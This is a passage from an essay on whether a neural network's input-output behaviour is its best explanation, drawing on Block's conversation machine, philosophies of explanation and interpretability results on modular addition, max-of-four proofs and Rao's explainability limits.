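The historical disputes concern input-output laws that were false or empty. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked what follows if the description of behaviour is perfect. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations lasting an hour. Its programmers write out every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a judge types an opening remark, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with that remark, picks one at random and types its second line. After each further remark from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far. No judge could fault its replies within the hour. Block thought that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

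Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. One objection is that people could credit any computer's cleverness to its programmers. But a program that works out its replies can respond to remarks its programmers never considered, whereas Block's programmers have considered every remark in advance. Another objection is that the list would be too long for anyone to build. Block only needed it to be possible in principle, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to cover imaginary cases too.

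Suppose the programmers of Block's machine modelled its replies on one of his aunts, so successfully that the two would answer alike in every conversation. The same table of inputs and outputs then describes both. For the machine, the table and the search procedure are a complete mechanistic explanation, because the machine produces each reply by finding a matching conversation and giving its next line. For the aunt, the table only records what she would say. The table therefore explains the machine but not the aunt, and nobody could tell this from the table alone.

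The two sealed thermostats, which matched through January, would have differed on a warm night in April. Block's aunt and her machine give the same replies to any remark a judge could make within the hour, but they respond differently to interference. Deleting one conversation from the machine's list makes it mishandle only that exchange, whereas an injury that erased the aunt's memories of Paris would change thousands of her conversations in related ways. When the second hour starts, the aunt can carry on talking, but the machine will have no replies left. Somebody who cares only about replies within the hour can ignore what is inside, but anyone who wants to repair, extend or alter the system needs to know what is there.

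### A dose of anaesthetic

Philosophers of science disagree about what an explanation is, so whether an input-output law can be one may depend on which of them is right. One such law is the dose-response curve for isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas. When patients aged about forty breathe it at a concentration of roughly 1.2 per cent, half of them don't move when the surgeon makes the first cut. At about 1.3 times that concentration, roughly 95 per cent keep still. The curve relates the concentration of gas to the proportion of patients who keep still, but it doesn't describe how the gas has this effect.

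Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the circumstances at the time. Hempel later allowed statistical laws as well, if they make the event very likely. On this account, the curve explains why a patient lay still at 1.6 per cent, but not why another lay still at 1.2 per cent, because the odds there were even. A well-known objection is that a description can meet Hempel's standard when it only predicts. For example, someone can deduce from a falling barometer and a reliable law about barometers that a storm is coming, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm.

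James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that a law explains an outcome if it shows how the outcome would have been different had someone intervened on the cause. A barometer reading doesn't explain a storm, because pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one. The dose-response curve does explain the proportion of patients who move, because anaesthetists can turn the gas up or down and the proportion changes as the curve predicts. Woodward's account is therefore the most helpful one for a behaviourist, and it resembles Skinner's own test, since he wanted laws that let people control behaviour. But some explanations of this kind are deeper than others, because they let us answer more questions about altered circumstances. The curve lets us predict the effect of changing the dose, but not the effect of damage to the patient's spinal cord or of a new gas.

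The philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver wrote in 2000 that explaining means describing a mechanism, meaning things and their activities, organised so that they regularly produce a certain result. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that philosophers in this tradition contrast mechanistic models with merely descriptive ones, which don't try to capture a system's causal structure. By this standard the curve is the phenomenon that needs explaining and doesn't itself explain anything.

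A 1993 experiment shows the kind of explanation the mechanists want. Ira Rampil and colleagues removed the forebrains of rats and found that keeping the animals still took the same concentration of isoflurane as before. Stillness therefore depends mainly on the gas's effect in the spinal cord. Anaesthetists could not have learned this from their dose-response curve, however precisely they measured it. It matters in an operating theatre because a patient who doesn't move isn't necessarily unconscious.

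Mechanists still need input-output descriptions. Williams and colleagues object to treating behavioural and mechanistic research as rivals. Studies of behaviour identify what needs explaining, and the pattern of a system's errors in odd cases can show which procedure it is using, much as the speed of a pianist's fingers did for Lashley. Williams and colleagues also describe mechanisms as nested inside one another. The firing of a nerve cell is a single activity in an explanation of a reflex, but it has its own mechanism, in which channels in the cell's membrane open and close. Every explanation has to stop at some level, and at that level it only describes how the parts respond to their inputs. An explanation of the thermostat box might stop at "this unit passes on a positive total when the living room is below 19 degrees", which is an input-output law about one unit. A mechanistic explanation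 contains many such laws, along with an account of how the parts connect.

Philip Kitcher argued in 1981 that science explains by unifying, which means deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A dose-response curve for one gas unifies very little. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found a broader rule that holds across substances with little else in common: the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it is needed to anaesthetise an animal. Kitcher's account would seem to favour a rule like this one. For most of the next century, researchers took it as a sign that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb found that the same substances also inhibit a firefly protein, in a preparation with no fat in it, at concentrations that follow the same rule. The rule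 unified the facts well, but it fitted two very different mechanisms, and the one most researchers had inferred from it was doubtful.

Daniel Wilkenfeld (2018) goes further and identifies understanding with compression. Roughly, a person understands something to the extent that they have a short representation from which they can generate useful information about it. By this measure the dose-response curve provides a modest degree of understanding, because two numbers, its midpoint and its steepness, summarize hundreds of operations.

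An input-output law can therefore be an explanation, on at least some respectable accounts. But the five-step argument works only if the law is the *best* explanation, and none of these accounts implies that. Woodward's account is among the most favourable to the curve, but it ranks explanations by how many questions they answer about what would happen in altered circumstances. An explanation that includes the spinal cord answers all the questions the curve answers, and others.

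### Systems that resist being taken apart

The mechanists' demand makes sense only if the system has parts with identifiable functions. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson examined this assumption in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), a study of how biologists have divided living things into parts. Scientists usually begin by supposing that each component of a system has its own task, then look for the component responsible for whatever they are studying. This works best when a system is what the economist Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable. Simon's example was an office building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer, so someone can study each room separately for a while with little error.

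In other systems, the parts influence one another so strongly that a part's behaviour on its own is a poor guide to what it does within the system. In the most extreme cases, no part has a task of its own. Such a system is holistic in the sense used in the second premise of the five-step argument. Bechtel and Richardson used neural networks as an example of how such a system might arise.

They treated the search for separate parts as one that can fail, and in their history of fermentation it partly failed. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner pressed a juice from yeast that turned sugar into alcohol without any living cells. He attributed this to a single substance, which he called zymase. Over the next few decades, biochemists found that about a dozen enzymes act one after another. The steps also depend on each other, since an early step consumes ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy,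 and a late step produces it.

No single part of yeast is responsible for fermentation, contrary to what Buchner thought, and nobody can say what one enzyme contributes without mentioning several others. Yet biochemistry students learn to draw the whole process on a single page. The third step of the argument, from "no part's contribution can be stated alone" to "no description is shorter than the whole", therefore doesn't hold for yeast. Fermentation has only a dozen or so steps, which follow a regular order, and a network with billions of weights may have no such short description. If it doesn't, the reason will be the number and variety of its interactions, because interdependence alone didn't prevent a short description of fermentation.

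### Is explaining the same as compressing?

The five-step argument uses compression twice, first to reject accounts of what happens inside because they are supposedly never short enough, and then to choose the input-output statement because it is the shortest. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the premise that every explanation is a shorter description, because some shorter descriptions may not be explanations.

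Some compressed descriptions plainly are not explanations. Queloz and Beckmann consider the program that makes a zip file, which shortens a text by finding recurring strings and common symbols. They accept that these regularities are real, and Grégoire Delétang and colleagues turned an ordinary file compressor into a crude generator of new text. But the regularities are in the notation, not in what the text describes. In Queloz and Beckmann's example, a stenographer who spots them while copying Brahe's catalogue in shorthand is no better at predicting where Venus will be next week, whereas Kepler is. They call compression "promiscuous" because people can shorten the same data by grasping quite different structures, so they ask what structure a given compression has captured.

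This question is useful for judging summaries of behaviour. For example, the correlation between early mornings and a lit boiler can be used to shorten the thermostat box's log. But it mostly reflects the weather and the length of winter nights, and it would hold about as well for the timer or the metal strip, so it is the wrong summary for someone who wants to understand the box.

The shortest account can also be harder to use than a longer one. Queloz and Beckmann take an example from formal logic, which usually has symbols for "and", "or", "not" and "if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single symbol meaning "not both" can replace them all. If we write it as a stroke, A | A means "not both A and A", or "not A". "A or B" becomes (A | A) | (B | B), meaning that A and B are not both false. Using only this symbol makes sentences longer, which is a disadvantage in everyday reasoning, but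 Sheffer's result showed logicians something about how the ordinary symbols are related. Whether a shorter description helps therefore depends on what people want to do with it.

Queloz and Beckmann allow for this by weighting the length of a rule according to how much simplicity matters, then adding the length of its exceptions. A physicist looking for a unifying law might set the weight high, and an ethnographer who cares about the particulars of one culture might set it low. So no single description of a system is best for all purposes. The phrase "the best explanation there is" in the argument's fifth step presupposes a particular weight.

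Their account partly supports the pessimists. In their view, the need to teach others keeps people's principles short, but a neural network trained only to predict well is under no such pressure. So they expect such networks to end up with what they call opaque understanding, which predicts accurately but is too complicated to communicate. If they are right, networks are hard to explain because of how they are trained. But the difficulty is in communicating what a network has learned, and it doesn't show that there is nothing to explain.

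### Right answers by the wrong steps

Two people add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in turn, and the other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, and they would also agree if the list stopped at a different number. Someone who explained the first person's answers by the second person's method would predict every answer correctly but misdescribe how the first person reached it.

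Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation of a network behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match. They define the second as a close match, layer by layer, between the values that the explanation predicts and the network's activations. Suppose someone explains the thermostat box by saying that its first unit measures how many degrees the living room is below 19. The unit's total should then be twice as large when the room is at 13 as when it is at 16. If the boiler lights at both temperatures but the totals are 3.1 and 3, the explanation has predicted the boiler's behaviour correctly but is wrong about what the unit measures.

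An input-output law can never be explanatorily faithful in this sense, because it doesn't describe the steps between input and output. So Block's table could accurately predict his aunt's responses and still leave out how she thinks.

Explanatory faithfulness isn't sufficient either. A copy of the network's weights matches every activation perfectly but explains nothing, so an explanation must also be something a person can understand. And "closely match" doesn't specify how closely, or by what measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this. They adopt the maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given precision, and they extend it to the choice of how to measure precision. Someone who must guarantee that a system is safe will need a closer match than someone who wants to slightly adjust its tone.

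Their account also offers an answer to Skinner's complaint that people infer inner causes from the behaviour they are meant to explain. Following Jacqueline Harding, they accept that a pattern of activations represents something only if it passes three tests. For the frost unit in the thermostat box, a researcher must first be able to tell from the unit's activation whether there is frost outside. Second, removing that information must make the box worse at its job. Third, writing a "frosty" value into the unit on a mild day must make the box behave as though there were frost. Skinner wanted independent evidence that outside conditions produce the inner state and that the inner state produces the behaviour. He doubted that anyone could get it, but anyone with a copy of a network's weights can try to get it for that network.

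### Can people follow what networks learn?

All of this assumes that people could follow the steps inside a network if somebody described them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain class, and its weak version is that they can understand most of it. In both versions, people have plenty of time, good explanations, and memory aids and other tools. The opposite possibility is that networks rely heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to the networks' behaviour but which nobody can translate into human terms.

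They present the principle as a conjecture, give no arguments that it is true, and leave others to define the "certain class". They base it on the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and hope that minds above some threshold can likewise understand one another. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because simulating something doesn't require understanding it. A patient person with enough paper could simulate a language model completely by carrying out every multiplication, but would understand it no better than Block's machine understands poetry.

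Some evidence for the weak version comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, for concepts that didn't appear in human play. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, together with the moves AlphaZero preferred. All four afterwards did better on new positions of the same kind. The result is only suggestive, because there were just four players and no comparison group that studied ordinary positions. The researchers had also selected concepts that seemed teachable. The study does at least show that people can learn some of what a network has learned without human examples. How much of the rest they could learn is unknown, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a convincing case against even the weak version should make their colleagues consider working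 on something else.

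## Is the input-output description really the shortest?

The fourth step of the argument is a claim about length, so anyone can test it by counting bits, as long as people agree on how to count. For the thermostat box, the comparison was 64 million rows against 21 weights. But a language model is very different from a box with three thermometers, and a fair comparison needs a measure of length that doesn't depend on terse writing or clever notation.

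The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces something exactly. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies it to functions, where the program has to return the right output for every input. Some things have no short program. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) gives random strings as an example. A record of a million coin tosses has no pattern, so its shortest program has to contain the whole record.

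Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently proved that switching computers changes any complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. This amount is negligible for a function that takes billions of bits to specify, but it can exceed the length of a one-line rule, so counts for very short descriptions are only rough.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. To rule out a shorter program, someone would have to run all the shorter ones, and some of those never stop, with no general method for telling which. But the length of any program that produces the right output, such as a compressed file together with the program that unpacks it, is an upper limit on the complexity.

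A network's weights, together with the few lines of code that run them, are also a description of its behaviour, because this program reproduces the behaviour exactly. The shortest exact description is therefore never much longer than the weights, and in this sense the fourth premise is nearly true of every network. But that shortest description is a program with steps of its own, and nobody may ever find it. People who recommend settling for inputs and outputs usually mean something they could write down, such as a table, a statistical summary or a short rule.

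### A table for ten tokens

If the rows of a full table follow a fixed order, the table can leave out the inputs, so its length is the number of inputs multiplied by the bits per output. An output with two possible values takes one bit, and one with 64 possible values takes six.

GPT-2, an early language model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257^10, or about 10^47, possible prompts of exactly ten tokens. Naming one token takes 15.6 bits, so a table that gives only the likeliest next token for each prompt needs about 1.6 × 10^48 bits. A full input-output description would be even longer, because a language model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

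The weights of a large model with a trillion 16-bit weights take up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes. The input-output table is 10^35 times longer, and each extra token in the prompt makes it another 50,257 times longer without adding any weights.

Even if only one in 10^20 of those prompts makes sense, a table of just the sensible ones would still be about 10^15 times longer than the weights. It would also need some way of telling which prompts belong in it.

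A language model's behaviour must be extremely regular for its table to have a description as short as the weights. Each bit can take two values, so the weights have 2 to the power 1.6 × 10^13 possible settings, while there are 2 to the power 1.6 × 10^48 possible tables. Nearly all tables of this size therefore have no description as short as the weights.

The AI Frontiers commentary objected that a model's terabytes would have to shrink a billionfold to fit into a paragraph. Those terabytes are already far smaller than a complete record of the model's inputs and outputs, so such a record isn't a shorter alternative. That doesn't make the remaining billionfold reduction any easier, and may make it harder, since training has already exploited much of the regularity.

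### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

A rule can also be shorter than a table of its inputs and outputs. In addition modulo 113, you add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and specifying one of 113 answers takes 6.82 bits, so the full table needs about 87,000 bits. In code, the rule is (a+b)%113, which is nine characters, or 72 bits.

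Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, to do this task. Their main network had one layer and, going by the layer sizes they give, about 227,000 weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 7.3 million bits, more than eighty times the length of the table. The researchers trained the network on only 30% of the sums.

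A network like this must contain a lot of unnecessary information. DeMoss and colleagues measured how much, using networks trained on the same arithmetic. They rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as far as they could without changing the network's loss by more than a set amount, then ran an ordinary compression program on the result. (Loss measures how badly a network's predicted probabilities fit the right answers.) This compressed the networks 30 to 40 times more than naive compression, which achieves little because much of what the weights contain is random residue from their starting values and from training. If naive compression hardly shrinks the file, their method leaves roughly 200,000 bits, still more than twice the size of the table.

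During training, the compressed size also rose while the network memorised its examples, then fell as it began to get unseen sums right. When DeMoss and colleagues trained networks without any pressure towards simplicity, the size tended to stay high and the networks never got unseen sums right. Compressed size is therefore a fair sign of whether a network contains something like a table or something like a rule, though it doesn't show what the rule is.

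Nanda and colleagues found that out by examining the weights and activations. Picture a clock face with 113 hours. Each number is a position on the rim, and to add b you turn the hand b hours further, so passing the top takes off 113 automatically. A network has no hand to turn, but it can get the same result from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is the angle the hand moves for each unit. The network's first step converts a and b into sines and cosines. Its middle layers use this identity and the matching one for sines to combine these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b). Finally, for each candidate answer c, the network calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

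One clock isn't enough, because some wrong answers land very close to the right one. On a clock whose hand moves 14 hours for each unit, an answer that is 8 too high lands 8 × 14 = 112 hours further on, one hour short of a full turn. It scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network uses five clocks, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 hours per unit, and adds up their scores. If the five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.6.

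Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablating (disabling) parts of the network. Removing any one of the five clocks, which they call frequencies, made the network much worse, while removing any of the other 51 frequencies did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with formulas of a single frequency each, which raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. The account isn't perfect, since the five clocks explain 95% of the variation in the network's scores and the other 79 units didn't fit the formulas well.

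A compact program for the procedure takes about 80 characters. One that spelled out every sine and cosine might take three times as many, which gives these approximate lengths:

| Description | Length in bits | Gets the answers right? | Matches the network's steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line rule | 72 | Yes | Doesn't cover them |
| Trigonometric procedure | 650 to 2,000 | Yes | Closely, with some units left over |
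| Full table | 87,000 | Yes | Doesn't cover them |
| Weights | 7.3 million | Yes | Exactly |

The rule is by far the shortest account of the behaviour, which supports the argument. But this network is a clear counterexample to the argument's third step, that no description of the inside is shorter than the inside itself. The trigonometric procedure describes the inside and is thousands of times shorter than the weights.

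### What the one-line rule leaves out

The rule gives every answer, so someone who only wants to know what the network answers doesn't need the five clocks. The longer account is useful for other questions, such as what happens if part of the network fails. If we know the procedure, we can predict that losing one of the five frequencies will do damage and that losing one of the others won't, which we couldn't do from the rule alone.

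The procedure also helps explain a delayed jump in accuracy during training, which researchers call grokking. The network soon got all its training sums right, but it kept failing on unseen sums until around its 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy on them rose quickly to nearly 100%. A tester who had only the training sums would have concluded thousands of passes too early that the network followed the rule.

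Nanda and colleagues told the two stages apart by deleting the five frequencies from the network's output and checking the training sums again. This should hardly affect a network that works from memory, while one that uses the clocks should fail. By this test, the clocks developed steadily between roughly pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. The sudden jump came afterwards, as the pressure towards small weights removed what the network had memorised. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the formation of such clocks to a "lottery ticket" effect, in which the random starting weights favour some features over others.

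*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks very similar to Nanda's often obey the same rule by a different procedure. They average the positions of the two numbers on the clock face instead of multiplying sines and cosines. The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between the two numbers, and doubling that angle gives the sum. But if the numbers are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is almost lost. The "pizza" procedure should therefore give weak scores for such pairs, even though the rule is the same for them as for any other pair. Changing the width of the network, or how strongly it uses attention (the step in which a transformer weighs its inputs against one another), can switch it abruptly from one procedure to the other.

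*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both procedures are versions of one more abstract procedure, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way of identifying a number from several partial clues. Each clock leaves a handful of candidates that score almost equally well, and only the right answer scores well on all the clocks. So whether two of these networks do the same thing depends on how much detail the description includes, and the input-output rule is the least detailed description.

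### Proving things about the largest of four numbers

Modular addition lets us compare the lengths of descriptions, but it doesn't show how useful an account of a network's internal workings is when it is only roughly right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They tried to prove that each network is right on at least a certain percentage of all inputs, using the shortest proofs they could find.

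The full table here has 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 rows, nearly 17 million, and takes about 100 million bits. The network has 8,320 weights, which take 266,000 bits. So the network is hundreds of times shorter than its table, unlike the network that adds modulo 113.

Each proof consists of a calculation on a network's weights and a general argument that the result never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Kolmogorov complexity instead measures the length of a program and ignores its running time, so a program that tries every input counts as very short even though the corresponding proof is very long.

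Trying every input took about 2^47 operations, roughly 140 trillion, and proved the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. This proof treats the network as a black box, as a strict behaviourist would.

The shorter proofs depend on how the networks work. Attention in these networks gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the output is mostly a copy of whichever numbers have the most weight. The weight grows about 3.4-fold each time a number goes up by one, so a 40 gets far more weight than a 20. But when the numbers are 39, 39, 39 and 40, the 40 gets only a little over half the weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of attention that deals with position, the average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

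Their first shortcut uses only part of this. The output is largely a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute, and Gross and colleagues proved that the network can't get a complicated sequence wrong unless it also gets a simpler one wrong. The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Checking only those, and assuming the worst about their order, took about 2^25 operations, or 34 million, and certified 95.3%. That is four million times less work, and it lowers the certified figure by less than five percentage points.

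To go further, Gross and colleagues stopped checking every combination of three numbers. Because the weight depends almost entirely on a number's size, they could group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case among them. This took about 2^21 operations, or two million, and certified 70.2%. The figure fell to 34.9% when they left out one trick, which stops two parts of the calculation from assuming different values for the same number.

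The network is right 99.92% of the time, but this proof guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%. The gap is the part of the network's success that the proof cannot account for. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents a tight guarantee and a proof that takes little computation as competing aims, so an explanation is better if it improves one without worsening the other.

The saving grows quickly with the size of the input. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers. Trying every input would take about 2^148 operations, which they estimate is around 2^70 times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The proof that checks sequences of three numbers certified 88.4% accuracy, on average, in under two minutes. Writing out the full input-output table for that task is impractical, so anyone who wants a guarantee about the network has to look inside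 it.

### Unexplained dimensions and errors without structure

Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether the shorter proofs reflected more understanding of the network. For each proof they counted the unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the behaviour in full if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were correct. Trying every input assumes nothing, so it leaves every score to be measured. The network scores 64 possible answers for each of nearly 17 million inputs, which makes about 2^30, or a billion, scores. The proof that certified 95.3% leaves about 2^14 dimensions, and the one that certified 70.2% leaves about 2^13. Across their 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

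This supports, with a qualification, the view that understanding a system shortens its description. Two to the power 13 is 8,192, almost the same as the number of weights in the network, so by this count the explanation is far shorter than the table but hardly shorter than the weights. Part of the reason is that Gross and colleagues never found a short account of the copying step and had to multiply out its matrices in full.

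They also ran into an obstacle that looks more general. The part of the network that compares sizes multiplies several weight matrices together. One pattern in the product is about 620 times stronger than the next, and replacing the product with that pattern alone causes only a small error. Replacing each matrix with a simple pattern before multiplying also causes only a small error in each matrix. But a proof has to allow for the worst way those errors could combine, and the resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the error that actually occurs, which makes the guarantee worthless.

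Rounding has the same effect in everyday sums. If someone rounds a thousand prices to the nearest pound before adding them up, each is off by up to 50p, so the total could be wrong by up to £500. The error is typically about £9, because most of the individual errors cancel. But someone who needs to be certain has to add up the pence, which is the work rounding was meant to save.

Gross and colleagues call these "structureless" errors, and they suspect that in many networks there is no short, humanly readable reason why the errors stay small. This is probably the best experimental support for the pessimists. A network can have a simple mechanism and still have errors that nobody can summarise, even if those errors are usually harmless. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens instead of seeking worst-case guarantees, which would mean giving up certainty.

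### Rectangles and shuffled cards

The same group of researchers returned to modular addition in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) to find out how much of it was understood. They point out that Nanda and colleagues described what enters and leaves the network's middle layer without saying how its units turn one into the other. An earlier analysis of the pizza networks had listed this layer's output for every possible input, but a table like that compresses nothing.

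Yip and colleagues studied pizza networks that add modulo 59 and found that the middle layer behaves like a method for estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle. The area under the curve is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where k sets the speed of one clock, so the sum of the rectangles gives the score that the network needs. The units' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle, as the method requires. With infinitely many units, the sum would equal the area exactly.

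A description in terms of a curve makes it possible to prove an upper limit on the error for all inputs at once, with an amount of work that grows with the number of weights and not the number of inputs. For the main network, the proven limits ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 of the size of the quantity being approximated, where a limit of 1 would be worthless. The true errors, which Yip and colleagues found by trying every input, were between 0.03 and 0.05. The proof therefore shows that the account is broadly right, but its limits are ten or more times too high. Yip and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors offset one another, which is the rounding problem again.

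Examining this layer also explained why the scores of these supposed pizza networks fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula. Most units also respond weakly to a second frequency, double their main one. This response adds to the score of the right answer in just those cases where the two numbers are nearly opposite and the pizza procedure is weak. Researchers had thought these networks were well understood, but their short description left out the second frequency.

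Another follow-up compared rival explanations of the same networks. Each network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings of five cards and outputs the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Mathematicians call such a collection of operations a group, and addition modulo 113 forms one too. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had extended Nanda's procedure to groups in general and proposed that a network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. A later team studied the same task and concluded that the networks instead sort reorderings into families that have similar effects.

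Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed, and then turned explanations into proofs as Gross and colleagues had done. They trained 100 networks on the 120 shuffles. The proof from the family explanation certified an accuracy of 0% for every network. The proof from Wu and colleagues' own explanation certified at least 95% for 45 of the 100, and its calculation ran about three times faster than trying every input. Their explanation also helps account for why networks learn one representation of shuffles much more often than another with the same number of dimensions, which the rule for combining shuffles does not explain. The common representation needs as few as 25 units, while the rare one needs at least 100.

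For about half of the networks, though, the new proof also gave 0%. These failures led Wu and colleagues to examine the networks, and they found that many departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, such as lacking units that it requires. A more common test, which disturbs parts of the network and checks whether the output changes as predicted, gave results in the expected direction even on a network that could not fit the family explanation. Wu and colleagues caution that 0% doesn't show that the family explanation is false, because a proof can also fail when its writer makes needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

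These networks are all tiny, and their tasks have exact definitions. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the approach to small language models but obtains no meaningful guarantee for a whole model.

### Which input-output description is short?

Gauderis and colleagues suggest a fair way to compare descriptions of a network. Researchers have the network itself, not just noisy measurements of it, so they can decide how much error to accept and then look for the simplest description within that limit.

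If the error limit is zero, the full input-output table always meets it. The table takes 87,000 bits for addition modulo 113, about 100 million for finding the largest of four numbers, and 1.6 × 10^48 for ten-token prompts. It is shorter than the network only when there are few possible inputs.

A short rule exactly describes the behaviour for addition modulo 113, but not quite for finding the largest of four numbers, because the networks of Gross and colleagues make occasional errors. On average, the rule "give the largest" mispredicts such a network's output on 0.08% of inputs, or about 13,000 sequences. An exact description has to list these exceptions. A plain list takes about 30 bits for each, or 400,000 bits in total, which is more than the weights take. A more efficient encoding would shrink the list to about the size of the weights. So the three-word rule is excellent if a few errors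 are acceptable, but the rule plus its exceptions saves almost nothing over the weights.

Here the mechanism also helps explain some of the exceptions. In these networks, the copying step is unreliable for numbers below about seven, so some mistakes should occur when all four numbers are that small. Only about one sequence in 8,000 meets that condition, so such sequences can account for at most about a seventh of the errors. The rest have no known pattern.

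A statistical summary is short, but guesses based on it can be wrong most of the time. In the table for addition modulo 113, every answer appears exactly 113 times. Someone who knows only this will guess the right answer less than 1% of the time. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, the best single guess is 63, which is right 6% of the time.

Rao distinguishes expected error, the average over the inputs that normally occur, from worst-case error, the largest error on any possible input. A summary of test results can have a small expected error, which is why such summaries are useful, but its worst-case error is unknown because it depends on inputs that were not tested.

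For a language model, nobody can build the full input-output table or has a short rule that predicts the next token. "It continues the text as a well-read person might" is short, but it would often predict the wrong word. That leaves statistical summaries, whose worst-case error nobody knows. Rao proves that any description much simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs, and this applies to summaries of behaviour as well as accounts of the mechanism.

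## Has it been proved that large networks cannot be explained?

Nobody has proved that large networks cannot be explained. Researchers have proved several narrower results that are easy to mistake for this, and many of them limit descriptions of behaviour as much as descriptions of mechanism.

### Shorter than the shortest program

The most general result is Rao's theorem that any description much simpler than a model must differ from it somewhere. Rao treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function that approximates it. The explanation error is the smallest error possible for an explanation of a given length. The explanation complexity is the shortest length that achieves a given error. If the rule "light below 19 degrees" gets the thermostat box wrong in one hour out of a hundred, and no rule of that length does better, the explanation error at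 that length is 1%.

The proof is short. Suppose an explanation has a shorter program than the model's own shortest program, yet gives the same output for every input. Then the explanation's program also computes the model, which contradicts the assumption that the model has no shorter program. So any explanation with a shorter program must differ from the model on at least one input. The proof is correct, but it does little more than spell out what "shortest" means.

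Rao's theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares an explanation's length with that of the shortest program that reproduces the model's behaviour, not with the size of the file of weights. A one-line rule can give all the answers of the network that adds modulo 113 without contradicting the theorem, because the shortest program for that behaviour is very short. Even when an explanation is shorter than that program, the theorem guarantees only that it disagrees with the model on at least one input, which might never occur.

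Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. This follows if "negligible" means no disagreement anywhere, since any explanation of fixed length will disagree somewhere with a complicated enough model. But a regulator who accepts a small error rate needs to know how fast the error falls as explanations get longer, and the theorem doesn't provide that.

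Rao has a stronger result for random functions, such as a table in which every row records a coin toss. Any explanation below a certain length will be wrong on at least a quarter of the rows. Rao states that this holds for explanations almost as long as the table, which can't be right, because someone who stores 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will be wrong on only about 20%. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, which is still a severe limit. But a language model is unlike a table of coin tosses, because its weights are far shorter than a table of its answers would be.

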